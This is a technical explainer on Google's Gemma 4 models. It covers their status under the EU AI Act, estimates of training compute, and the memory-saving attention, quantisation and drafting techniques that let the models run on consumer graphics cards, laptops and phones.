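The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties. According to the text of the law reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The provider doesn't need to release training code or datasets, so a model can qualify for the exemption without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

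| Duty of the provider | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Lifted | Applies |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Lifted | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
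| Publish a summary of training content | Applies | Applies |
| Cooperate with the authorities | Applies | Applies |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect its security | Does not apply | Applies |

The Commission also expects the provider not to monetise the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, but the AI Office will base enforcement on them. Google doesn't charge for Gemma 4's weights. It sells cloud hosting for the models, but people can download them without buying it, so Gemma 4 probably qualifies.

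The old Gemma terms probably would not have qualified as a "free and open-source licence", because they restricted how the models could be used. This is arguable, since the exemption doesn't state whether every restriction on use disqualifies a licence. Gemma 3 came out before these duties took effect in August 2025, so Google has until August 2027 to comply for that model.

The change of licence may therefore have spared Google some documentation for Gemma 4, though perhaps not much, since Google already writes a model card and a technical report for developers. It wouldn't need a representative in any case, because the summary lists Google Ireland Limited as the provider. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, confirmed that the company had also signed the voluntary code for general-purpose models in 2025.

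### An estimate of training compute

The exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as the compliance guide *GPAI models* explains. Google hasn't published a figure for Gemma 4, but a standard rule of thumb gives a rough one:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If 31B trained on 10 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

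6 × (31 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a little under a fifth of the threshold. The 10 trillion figure is an assumption, chosen because it is a round number and the boundary between two of the template's size bands. The 31B model would have needed about 54 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations.

The same formula works for the other sizes. For 26B-A4B, it uses the 3.8 billion parameters active for each token. The table also includes a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, above which the European Commission treats a model that generates language as general-purpose.

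| Model | Operations if trained on 10 trillion tokens | Tokens needed for 10²³ operations | Tokens needed for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1.4 × 10²³ | 7.2 trillion | 725 trillion |
| E4B | 2.7 × 10²³ | 3.7 trillion | 370 trillion |
| 12B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.4 trillion | 139 trillion |
| 26B-A4B | 2.3 × 10²³ | 4.4 trillion | 439 trillion |
| 31B | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 trillion | 54 trillion |

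E2B could be above or below the lower threshold, depending on how many tokens it was trained on, but Google includes it in the summary for general-purpose models.

These estimates cover only pre-training, not post-training, the image and audio encoders, or the compute used to generate synthetic data with Gemini 3. Reinforcement learning can take a lot of compute because the model has to generate many long attempts. But if the 31B model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, these extras would have to exceed four times its pre-training compute for it to cross the threshold. All five models therefore probably fall below it. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

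Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes Gemma 4 may become a provider with duties of its own, particularly if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For 31B, on the same assumption, that would mean training on over three trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would use about one ten-thousandth of the original compute. Companies that become providers have to report only the data they used for the modification, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

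## How do the larger models run on a single graphics card or laptop?

The larger Gemma 4 models fit on consumer hardware mainly because Google offers compressed versions, which use about five bits per weight instead of 16. Compression shrinks the 31B model from 64 GB to 19.2 GB, which fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The 12B model shrinks from 24 GB to less than 8 GB, which leaves room for other programs on a 16 GB laptop. Google also changed the attention layers so that long texts need less memory, and it supplies small drafter models that speed up the output.

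### What fills the memory

The weights take up a fixed amount of memory. In the 16-bit format of the original release, each weight takes two bytes, so 31 billion weights need a little over 60 GB. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists 64 GB for the 31B model, while *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (Bainsla, 2026) gives 62.6 GB.

Most of the remaining memory goes to the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. The cache is used in attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. The model represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. An ordinary attention layer multiplies this vector by three matrices to produce three more vectors, called the query, key and value. The query represents the kind of information that would help with this token, the key represents the kind the token can supply, and the value is that information.

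To process a token, the layer compares the token's query with the key of every token so far. For each key, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Tokens with higher totals get more weight when the layer averages all the values. In "The suitcase was heavy, so Anna dragged it", the query for "it" might match the key for "suitcase", and the value for "suitcase" would then make up most of the average.

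To generate each new token, the model needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, but not their queries, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains. The software therefore stores the keys and values instead of recalculating them at every step.

Each layer makes several such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads. Storing separate keys and values for every head would take a lot of memory, so groups of heads share them. In the layers of the 31B model that cover the whole text, 32 heads share four sets of keys and values.

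### Local and global layers

Most layers in Gemma 4 are local, meaning they process only recent text. In the three larger models, one global layer follows every five local layers. A local layer covers the last 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, while a global layer covers all of the text. The 31B model has 50 local and 10 global layers, 12B has 40 and 8, and 26B-A4B has 25 and 5. The final layer is always global.

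A local layer's cache stops growing at 1,024 tokens, because the software can discard anything older. Bainsla gives the dimensions of the layers in 31B, which are enough to calculate the cache for a text of 32,768 tokens with two bytes per number:

local: 50 layers × 16 heads × 256 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes × 1,024 tokens ≈ 0.84 GB

global: 10 layers × 4 heads × 512 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes × 32,768 tokens ≈ 2.68 GB

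The cache takes about 3.5 GB in total. If the local layers also kept all 32,768 tokens, they alone would need 26.8 GB, and the whole cache would be over eight times as large.

The drawback is that information from early in a text reaches a local layer only indirectly, after a global layer has mixed it into the vectors of more recent tokens. Google adopted the five-to-one pattern with Gemma 3. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) shows that even seven local layers per global layer had little effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Those tests used text-only models. Perplexity is also an average over all tokens, most of which depend mainly on nearby words, so a model could have low perplexity and still fail to find a detail from 50 pages earlier.

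Gemma 4 provides better evidence that the pattern can work. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the 31B model scored 96.4% with 128K tokens, while the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 66.0%. Both models have five local layers per global layer, so the pattern alone can't explain Gemma 3's lower score.

### Keys that double as values

Since the global layers hold most of the cache in a long text, Google made two further changes to them. The first was to remove the matrix that produces values. A global layer in 12B, 26B-A4B or 31B calculates one vector per head, rescales it to a standard size and uses the result as the value. It then derives the key from the value:

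key = rotate(scale × value)

The scale is a fixed set of numbers from training, and the rotation encodes the token's position. E2B and E4B keep separate keys and values.

The Gemma Team credits this method to *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?* by Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026), who trained small language models from scratch on 10 billion tokens, changing only the attention matrices. Sharing keys and values halved the cache and raised perplexity by 3.1% in a model with 300 million parameters and by 2.5% in one with 1.2 billion. Merging queries with keys instead raised perplexity by 4.9% and saved no cache, and using one matrix for queries, keys and values raised it by 25.4%.

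Kayyam and colleagues attribute the difference to the vectors' roles. If queries and keys are identical, the comparison is symmetrical, so "it" would match "suitcase" exactly as strongly as "suitcase" matches "it". Making keys and values identical doesn't create this symmetry. In ordinary models, the matrices for keys and values were already fairly alike, with a cosine similarity of 0.73 (1 would mean they point in the same direction), compared with 0.42 for queries and keys.

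These experiments are only rough guidance for Gemma 4. The test models were at most a tenth the size of 12B, and they shared keys and values in every layer, while Gemma 4 does so in one layer out of six. The loss in quality may well be smaller in Gemma 4, but Google hasn't published a comparison of the same model with and without this sharing.

### Rotation on a quarter of each key

The second change concerns word order. The comparison of queries and keys ignores token positions, so by itself it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Gemma models add position information with rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle that depends on the token's position. When the layer compares a query at position 100 with a key at position 97, the positions affect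 the result only through their difference of three.

The pairs turn at different speeds. In the standard version, the fastest turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of that. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) studied how the first-generation Gemma 7B used these pairs. Some heads relied on the fast pairs to find a particular position, such as the token just before the current one. But the model used the slow pairs most, apparently to match tokens by meaning, since the distance between tokens hardly affects them. In a very long text, even the slow pairs eventually turn far enough to disrupt this matching.

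Barbero and colleagues therefore proposed p-RoPE, which stops rotating the slowest pairs. p is the fraction of pairs that still rotate, and Gemma 4 uses p = 0.25 in its global layers. In the 31B model, each key in those layers has 512 numbers, or 256 pairs. Only 64 pairs rotate, which leaves 384 of the 512 numbers unaffected by position.

The original experiments don't clearly support such a low setting. Barbero and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter Gemma models with different values of p and measured perplexity on a dataset called Wiki:

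| Share of pairs that rotate | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.859 |
| 25% (the setting in Gemma 4) | 4.530 |
| 75% | 4.441 |
| All | 4.463 |

Rotating a quarter of the pairs was about 1.5% worse than rotating all of them. But these models had a context window of only 8,000 tokens, and the researchers expected p-RoPE to be most useful in longer texts, which they lacked the resources to test. Google may also have chosen to rotate only a small share of the pairs to save memory, because the unrotated part of a key needs no separate space in the cache.

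### How the cache could shrink by 37.5%

The Gemma Team says its changes reduce the cache of the global layers by up to 37.5% but doesn't show the calculation. The following reconstruction gives exactly that figure.

An ordinary layer stores two full vectors per token and head, a key and a value. In Gemma 4, three quarters of the key is simply the value multiplied by fixed numbers, so the software doesn't need to store that part. It needs the full value and the rotated quarter of the key:

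(1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625, a reduction of 37.5%

For 31B, that means 512 + 128 = 640 numbers instead of 1,024. Bainsla derives the saving in the same way and shows how to use it. Rather than multiplying every stored value by the fixed scale to recover its key, the software multiplies the current query by the scale once. The attention score then has two parts:

score = (rotated query × stored rotated key) + (scaled unrotated query × matching part of value)

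In principle, the cache could store only the 512 numbers of the value, since the software could work out the rotated part from the value and the token's position. That would halve the cache, but the software would have to redo the rotation for every earlier token at every step.

Most users don't get the 37.5% saving yet. Bainsla read the code of several widely used programs for running models, including vLLM, SGLang and Hugging Face's Transformers, and found none that stored the shared numbers only once. They store a full key and a full value, as they would for any other model.

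Bainsla modified vLLM to test the saving. The whole cache for one request to 31B fell from 3.5 GB to 2.6 GB at 32K tokens, and from 6.2 GB to 4.4 GB at 64K. The proportional saving was below 37.5% because the local layers didn't shrink and some of the reserved memory stayed empty. In an accuracy test, two of 432 final answers changed, both from wrong to right, which is within the normal variation between runs. The longest prompts in the test had 7,700 tokens, so it doesn't cover the lengths at which the saving is most useful.

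A smaller cache mainly lets one card handle more requests at once. With about 16 GB set aside for the cache, the modified software handled four 32K-token requests instead of three, and total output rose by 24%. At 64K tokens, both versions could fit only two requests, and the modified one was 4% slower. A single user would gain room for longer texts but no speed.

### Expert routing in 26B-A4B

In each layer of 26B-A4B, the experts run after attention. A small router uses the token's vector to score all 128 experts, and the layer combines the outputs of the eight highest-scoring experts with the shared expert's output.

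Each of the 30 layers has its own router, which picks eight experts for each token, so one token uses 240 selections in all. A single layer has about 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight. The software can't identify the experts a token will need in a layer until that layer's router has run.

This is why all the experts have to stay in memory. If a laptop kept them on a drive that reads 5 GB per second, it could spend up to about half a second per token loading the active weights, which take up 2.8 GB in compressed form.

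The model is fast when everything is in memory. To generate a token for a single user, a graphics card has to read all the weights involved, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. In 16-bit form, the card reads 7.6 GB per token for 26B-A4B and 64 GB for 31B. Jarvislabs, a company that rents out graphics cards, measured 177.1 tokens per second for 26B-A4B and 40.3 for 31B without a drafter. The mixture-of-experts model, 26B-A4B, requires reading about an eighth as much data but was only 4.4 times as fast, presumably because routing and attention also take time.

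### Quantisation and the Q4_0 format

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values so that it needs fewer bits. For the larger models, Google uses Q4_0, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers. Q4_0 divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one 16-bit scale for each block. Each weight becomes a four-bit whole number from −8 to 7, which the software multiplies by the block's scale to recover an approximate weight.

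If a block's scale is 0.01, for example, the software stores a weight of 0.034 as 3 and later reads it as 0.03, while it stores 0.036 as 4 and reads it as 0.04. A block of 32 four-bit weights and one 16-bit scale takes up 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. The published sizes of the Gemma 4 models work out at about five bits per weight, probably because some parts stay at a higher precision.

Rounding a model's weights makes it somewhat less accurate. The usual method, post-training quantisation, rounds the weights of a finished model and accepts the errors. Google instead used quantisation-aware training, in which the model calculates its answers with rounded weights while training adjusts the underlying precise weights to reduce the resulting mistakes. The final weights still work well after rounding.

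The Gemma Team gives few details of the procedure for Gemma 4. For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind trained each finished model for about 5,000 extra steps to match the unrounded model's predictions. Lacombe and Sanseviero say the Gemma 4 versions are better than those made by post-training quantisation, which they describe as already effective. The technical report claims "minimal impact on quality" but doesn't compare the benchmark scores of the original and quantised models, so users with demanding tasks may want to run their own tests.

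### The memory sum

The technical report gives the size of each model in both forms and the size of the cache for 32K tokens with one byte per number. These figures cover text only.

| Model | Weights, 16-bit | Weights, Q4_0 | Cache at 32K tokens | Q4_0 weights plus cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31B | 64.0 GB | 19.2 GB | 1.10 GB | 20.3 GB |
| 26B-A4B | 52.0 GB | 16.2 GB | 0.28 GB | 16.5 GB |
| 12B | 24.0 GB | 7.65 GB | 0.28 GB | 7.9 GB |

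On a 24 GB card, the 31B model leaves nearly 4 GB for the vision encoder, the drafter and the temporary results of calculations. The 26B-A4B model is slightly too big for a 16 GB card but fits easily in 24 GB. A laptop with 16 GB can run the 12B model and still have about half its memory left for the operating system and other programs.

The cache figure for 31B is probably too low. With Bainsla's layer dimensions, storing a full key and value for every token would take 1.76 GB at one byte per number, and the 640-number layout would take 1.26 GB. Storing only the value would take 1.09 GB, so the Gemma Team may have assumed that software would store only the value. With current programs, the cache should take about 0.7 GB more than the table shows, and the total still fits on a 24 GB card.

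Very long texts are harder to fit in memory. At the full 256K tokens, the same calculation gives a cache of 11.2 GB for 31B, which brings the total to about 30 GB, too much for a 24 GB card. On an 80 GB data-centre card, the uncompressed model's weights leave about 16 GB for the cache in Bainsla's set-up, but a full-length text needs about 22 GB at two bytes per number. The model can handle the advertised context window and run on the advertised hardware, but users can't always do both at once without compressing the cache or the weights.

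### Drafting several tokens at once

The drafters speed up text generation by reducing how often the card has to read the weights, which is the slow part. In Bainsla's test of 31B, with three long requests running at once, the weights made up about 85% of the data the card read at each step. Once the card has read them, it can apply them to five tokens in little more time than to one. Normally it can't, because the model needs each token before it can calculate the next. A drafter guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all together.

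Gemma 4's drafters are small because they reuse the main model's work. Each has four layers, three local and one global. It starts from the main model's last-layer output for the latest token and reads the main model's KV cache, so it doesn't need to process the prompt itself.

The drafter does not have to change the output. If the software always picks the most probable token, it keeps only the drafter's guesses that come before the first mismatch with the main model's choices.

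When the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the standard rule is to accept a guess with this probability:

main model's probability / drafter's probability (or 1, if the result is higher)

Suppose the main model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, while the drafter gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 20%. The software accepts "cat" three times out of four (0.6 / 0.8), so "cat" appears in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of cases. It always accepts "dog", which gives 20%, and replaces each rejected "cat" with "dog", which adds another 20%. The final probabilities, 60% and 40%, match the main model's. In practice, small rounding differences can still change an occasional word.

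The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. If each guess has the same chance *a* of being accepted and the drafter makes *k* guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is:

(1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *a*)

With four guesses, each with an 80% chance of being accepted, this gives about 3.4 tokens per pass. The real speed-up is a little lower because drafting and checking take time.

Independent tests of 31B broadly confirm Google's claim of up to about three times the speed. Jarvislabs measured an increase from 40.3 to 125.3 tokens per second. Two developers tested the drafters on compact desktop chips, one on AMD's Strix Halo in *Gemma 4 MTP Assistant* and the other on Nvidia's GB10 in *Gemma 4 MTP on GB10*. Their results for 31B were even better:

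| Test | Speed-up for 31B | Speed-up for 26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Jarvislabs | 3.1× | 1.5× |
| *Gemma 4 MTP Assistant* (Strix Halo) | 3.7× | 1.45× |
| *Gemma 4 MTP on GB10* | 3.5× | 1.8× |

The 26B-A4B model gains much less from the drafter because its tokens don't all use the same weights. Five tokens that each chose eight experts at random would need about 35 different experts per layer, so the card would have to read over four times as many expert weights as for one token. Neighbouring tokens probably share more experts than that, but Google warns that the drafter may bring no gain for a single user on some hardware. A server that handles many requests together does better, since different requests often need the same experts. In Jarvislabs' tests with 26B-A4B, another drafting method, DFlash, reached 306.4 tokens per second, compared with 264.2 for Google's drafter.

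### The 12B model without encoders

12B has no separate encoders, so it handles images differently from 26B-A4B and 31B. Those two models use a vision encoder with 27 layers. It divides an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, relates the patches to one another and merges each group of nine into one token, which covers 48 × 48 pixels.

In 12B, a token covers the same area, but the model barely processes the image before passing it to the layers that handle text. A patch of 48 × 48 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 6,912 numbers. A single matrix turns these into a vector as long as a text token's, and the model adds information about the patch's row and column. The layers that handle text then also have to recognise shapes, letters and objects.

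Sound is even simpler to process. The recording has 16,000 samples per second, so each 40-millisecond slice contains 640 numbers, and a 30-second clip becomes 750 tokens. The slices arrive in order, like words, so they need no extra position information.

This design saves about 1 GB compared with a 16-bit vision encoder of the usual size. Google DeepMind points out that it also simplifies fine-tuning, since developers can train the whole model in one pass. For instance, a company that wants the model to read its forms doesn't need to adjust an encoder separately.

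The disadvantage appears when images have a low resolution. The Gemma Team tested all the models with up to 1,120 tokens per image and again with up to 280. InfographicVQA asks questions about infographics, and OmniDocBench measures errors in converting documents to text:

| Test | Image tokens | 12B | 26B-A4B | E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU Pro (questions with images, higher is better) | 1,120 | 69.1 | 73.8 | 52.6 |
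| | 280 | 67.7 | 73.2 | 51.4 |
| InfographicVQA (higher is better) | 1,120 | 88.4 | 89.3 | 70.0 |
| | 280 | 58.7 | 77.8 | 54.8 |
| OmniDocBench (lower is better) | 1,120 | 0.164 | 0.149 | 0.181 |
| | 280 | 0.408 | 0.269 | 0.307 |

At the high setting, 12B comes close to 26B-A4B at reading infographics and documents. At the low setting, it loses 30 points on InfographicVQA, compared with 11.5 for 26B-A4B, and makes more errors on documents than the much smaller E4B. With 280 tokens, an A4 page shrinks to roughly 675 × 955 pixels, which makes small print hard for any model to read. The encoders in the other models seem to help with this, but the comparison isn't conclusive because Google hasn't released a 12B model with an encoder. Google advises using the high setting for small print, and this seems to matter most for 12B. Scores on general questions about images, as in MMMU Pro, barely drop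 at the low setting.

12B handles speech about as well as E4B, which has a 305-million-parameter audio encoder but a much smaller language model. The Gemma Team tested both on translating speech into English and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Across the six languages with reported scores for both models, 12B averages 41.5 and E4B 41.0. The model card shows a larger lead, 38.5 to 35.5, but its average for 12B leaves out Chinese, E4B's weakest language in the technical report. 12B might be expected to translate better because its language model is more than twice the size of E4B's, so removing the encoder may have reduced its accuracy on speech too.

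## How do the small models run on a phone?

E2B and E4B fit on phones partly because much of each model is lookup tables that can stay in the phone's storage. Google also compressed the remaining weights to roughly three or four bits each. E2B is a 2.58 GB download and needs about 1.5 to 1.7 GB of memory. On the fastest phones, it starts to answer within half a second and writes faster than people read. E4B is slower. A Raspberry Pi may take over a minute to finish an answer.

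### What "effective" leaves out

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists the size of each part, so the parameter counts are easy to add up:

| Part | E2B | E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Main embedder | 0.40B | 0.67B |
| Core layers | 1.87B | 3.94B |
| **Effective parameters** | **2.27B** | **4.61B** |
| Per-layer embeddings | 2.34B | 2.82B |
| Image and audio encoders | 0.46B | 0.46B |
| **Total** | **5.07B** | **7.89B** |

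The main embedder is also a lookup table, which turns each token into the vector that the first layer receives. Its parameters count as effective because the model uses the table again at the end, comparing its final vector with every row to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

E4B has slightly more effective parameters than the 4.5 billion Google advertises. The effective count roughly indicates how much computation a model does for each token, while the total parameter count determines how much storage it needs.

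### How per-layer embeddings work

An ordinary language model looks up each token once, before the first layer. E2B does so again in each of its 35 layers, and the published totals imply that each row of the per-layer tables has 256 numbers:

262,000 tokens × 35 layers × 256 numbers ≈ 2.35 billion parameters

The same calculation for E4B's 42 layers gives 2.82 billion.

Suppose the text contains the token "bank". When the calculation reaches layer 10, the software takes the row for "bank" from that layer's table. The layer shrinks its current vector for the token from about 1,500 numbers to 256, multiplies them by the numbers in the row, expands the result to the original length and adds it to the vector. The row is the same whether "bank" means a river bank or a savings bank, but the result differs because the current vector contains information from the rest of the sentence.

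For each token, the model needs only 35 × 256 = 8,960 numbers from the tables, or about 4.5 KB at four bits per number. If Google had put those 2.34 billion parameters into ordinary matrices, the model would have to read and multiply all of them for every token, which would roughly double its work.

The tables can also stay out of fast memory, unlike the experts in 26B-A4B, because the token alone determines which rows E2B needs. The software can therefore fetch all 35 rows before the first layer runs. LiteRT-LM, Google's program for running language models on small devices, uses memory mapping, so the operating system loads only the parts of a file that the program reads.

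Google hasn't published a comparison of E2B with and without the tables, so it is unclear how much they improve the answers.

### Download size and working memory

The technical report lists E2B's weights at 4.6 GB in 16-bit form and 0.8 GB after quantisation. Both figures appear to leave out the per-layer embeddings. At two bytes each, the effective parameters take up 4.5 GB, while all five billion take up about 10 GB.

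The compressed E2B download is 2.58 GB. LiteRT Community's *gemma-4-E2B-it-litert-lm*, the model's page on Hugging Face, lists 0.79 GB of decoder weights, which always stay in memory, and 1.12 GB of embeddings, which the software memory-maps. The other 0.67 GB is presumably mostly the image and audio components, which load only when an app needs them. For E4B, the technical report gives 2.3 GB, but the file is 3.65 GB.

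Google measured E2B's peak memory use at 1.7 GB on a Galaxy S26 Ultra's processor and 1.5 GB on a Raspberry Pi 5. E4B peaked at 3.3 GB and 3.1 GB on the same devices. Some of Google's other readings look too low. On an iPhone 17 Pro, for example, Google reported 0.6 GB for E2B, which is less than its decoder weights alone take up, so the measurement must have left out some of the memory in use.

The phone also needs memory for its operating system and other apps. The Decoder lists a minimum of 6 GB of RAM for E2B and 8 GB for E4B.

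### Sharing the cache between layers

The small models combine local and global attention layers, like the larger ones, but they save cache memory differently. In E2B, 20 of the 35 layers calculate only their own queries and reuse another layer's keys and values instead of calculating and storing their own. In E4B, 18 of the 42 layers do this.

If the same proportion of local and global layers share the cache, it shrinks by 57% in E2B and 43% in E4B. The technical report gives the cache size for 32K tokens as 0.05 GB for E2B and 0.14 GB for E4B, which is small next to the weights. Sharing also reduces the computation in those layers when the model processes a prompt.

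### Two-bit and four-bit weights

For phones, Google uses a "mobile" format that mixes two-bit and four-bit weights. A two-bit weight can take only four values, so rounding matters much more than in Q4_0. Google again used quantisation-aware training to limit the damage.

The mobile format has one scale for each channel, meaning a whole row of a weight matrix, whereas Q4_0 has one for every 32 weights. The mobile format's scales take up almost no space as a result. The format also rounds activations, the intermediate results of the calculation, to eight bits, so the chip can work with small whole numbers, which phone hardware multiplies quickly.

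The published sizes come to about 2.8 bits per effective parameter for E2B and 4.0 for E4B. Google therefore seems to have used few two-bit weights in E4B, which would explain why it takes up almost three times as much memory as E2B despite having only twice as many effective parameters.

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) provides independent evidence on the loss of quality, using an offline medical assistant built on E4B for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The compressed model on an Android device answered medical questions at least as well as a Q4_0 version on a server. Both versions were quantised, however, so this test can't show how much quality either lost compared with the original.

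### The smaller audio encoder

Both small models use the same audio encoder, which has 305 million parameters, compared with 680 million in Gemma 3n. Its size on disk fell from 390 MB to 87 MB, and it now uses about 2.3 bits per parameter. Google used two-bit, four-bit and eight-bit weights in different parts of the encoder.

Speech recognition and translation improved nonetheless. The Gemma Team tested translation from seven languages into English, scored with BLEU (higher is better):

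| | Gemma 3n | Gemma 4 | Improvement in translation | Improvement in transcription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 31.6 | 35.4 | 12% | 17% |
| E4B | 34.7 | 38.2 | 10% | 12% |

Translation scores rose in all seven languages, most in Russian. The language models also changed between the two generations, so the new encoder may not be responsible for the improvement. Still, the results show that Google could make the encoder much smaller without making the whole system worse at speech.

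Compressed to eight-bit numbers, the image encoder needs 200 MB of memory instead of 400 MB, and on newer hardware it takes 44% less time than the one in Gemma 3n.

### Speed on phones and the Raspberry Pi

Google said in its launch post that the small models run offline with "near-zero latency" on phones, the Raspberry Pi and Nvidia's Jetson boards. On the best phones, this is roughly true of the wait for the first word but not of the time to a complete answer, and it isn't true of the Raspberry Pi.

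Android Authority's *I tested Google’s upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) describes an independent test on a Pixel 10 Pro XL in April. The tester ran a preview of Nano 4, Google's Android version of E2B and E4B, on the phone's AI chip. The E2B variant averaged 19 tokens per second, twice the 9.6 of the previous Gemini Nano. The E4B variant averaged 5.3 and sometimes fell to 2. People read about 5 to 10 tokens per second, so the E2B variant is comfortable to use, while the E4B variant barely keeps up with reading speed.

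In *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, published on launch day, Chou and Chang (2026) promised "up to 4x" the speed of previous versions. Android Authority measured only half that on average. The E2B variant also regularly wrote 50% more text than its predecessor, so it often finished no sooner. These results are approximate because the tester estimated token counts from character counts and Google was still optimising the software.

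Google's own tests of the open models gave higher speeds. The last column below estimates the total time for an answer of 200 tokens, or about 150 words:

| Test | Model | Tokens per second | Wait for first token | 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android Authority, Pixel 10 Pro XL, AI chip | Nano 4 (E2B) | 19 | Not reported | About 10 s |
| | Nano 4 (E4B) | 5.3 | Not reported | About 38 s |
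| Google, Galaxy S26 Ultra, graphics processor | E2B | 52 | 0.3 s | 4 s |
| | E4B | 22 | 0.8 s | 10 s |
| Google, Galaxy S26 Ultra, main processor | E2B | 47 | 1.8 s | 6 s |
| | E4B | 18 | 5.3 s | 16 s |
| Google, iPhone 17 Pro, graphics processor | E2B | 56 | 0.3 s | 4 s |
| | E4B | 25 | 0.9 s | 9 s |
| Google, Raspberry Pi 5, main processor | E2B | 8 | 7.8 s | 33 s |
| | E4B | 3 | 20.5 s | 87 s |

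Google's waiting times are for a prompt of about 1,000 tokens. Shorter prompts get a faster response. At the measured reading speed, E2B on the Raspberry Pi would process a 100-token prompt in less than a second. Google's table has no results for a Jetson board.

Apps can't always use the fast graphics processor. Ren set the medical assistant to use the main processor by default because that works on more devices. Ren estimated that answering 1,209 test questions on the device would have taken about 12 hours, or about 36 seconds each.

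Thinking mode adds to the wait. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer takes E2B 19 seconds at the Galaxy's top speed and about two minutes on the Raspberry Pi. Most of Google's published benchmark scores for the small models come from this mode, so a user who turns it off to get quicker replies may get worse answers than the scores suggest.

The software matters too. In *Taking a look at Gemma 4 E2B (QAT)*, pt13762104 (2026) measured 15 to 20 tokens per second on ordinary processors with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. The developer concluded that LiteRT-LM was "the first viable option for phone inference".

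Google says a drafter can speed up generation by up to 2.2 times on a phone's graphics processor and 1.5 times on its main processor. The drafters for E2B and E4B save time by scoring about 4,000 likely tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. But Google warns that drafting may slightly slow E2B down on the main processor when the model writes free-form text.

### Heat and battery use

Phones have no fans, so they slow down when a model runs for long. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) tested language models under sustained load, with one-second pauses between runs. Speed fell by 15% on a Galaxy S24 Ultra and by 41.5% on an iPhone. The study predates Gemma 4, but if E2B slowed by 41.5% on the iPhone 17 Pro, it would still produce 33 tokens per second. The slowdown would therefore matter more for background agents than for someone reading a reply.

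Chou and Chang also claimed that the new model uses up to 60% less battery than previous versions, but they didn't explain how Google measured this or give the energy use per answer.

In *The Battery Price of edge AI*, Guégain and Coignion (2026) measured older models, including Gemma 3, on a Pixel 8 and an iPhone 14. On average, the phones used three times as much energy per token as a server that handled 100 requests together. A server that handled one request at a time used 5.4 times as much, so a phone is more efficient than a private server with a single user.

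Guégain and Coignion attributed 88–90% of the carbon footprint of local use to manufacturing the phone. Heavy use wears out the battery, and people often replace the whole phone when that happens.

They also found that four-bit weights used the least energy on both phones, less than two-bit weights, so a smaller file won't necessarily save power. The energy measurements may not apply to Gemma 4's mobile format, which stores two-bit weights differently and runs on different software.

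### AI Edge Gallery and AICore

The easiest way to try the open models is AI Edge Gallery, Google's free app for Android and iPhone. Willison (2026) tried E2B on an iPhone and called it "both fast and genuinely useful" (*Google AI Edge Gallery*). The app can answer questions about images, transcribe speech and use small tools such as an interactive map.

Developers can include Gemma 4 E2B in an app through LiteRT-LM, under the Apache licence, but the download is over 2.5 GB. If three apps each include E2B, the phone stores three copies.

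AICore, an Android system service, avoids this by keeping one copy of Gemini Nano for all apps. Nano 4 has two variants, which 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) lists as Fast, based on E2B, and Full, based on E4B. Developers could start using a preview on 2 April, and Google promised that code written for it would also work on phones with the finished Nano 4.

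AICore gives developers less control than their own copy of the weights would. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* says that an app may use the model only while the app is open on the screen, and that it receives an error if it exceeds its quota of requests or battery use. A voice recorder app couldn't use AICore to summarise the day's recordings overnight, but it could with its own copy of E2B. Google also applies separate terms of service to these APIs.

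### Gemini Nano 4 in late 2026

Li reported in *Gemini Intelligence and Gemini Nano 4 launch with Galaxy Z Fold 8* that Nano 4 first shipped in July 2026, on Samsung's new folding phones. By late August, Google listed four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung foldables as supported. The list was the same in early November, so Nano 4 was still limited to a few expensive phones. The Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 still ran the previous version.

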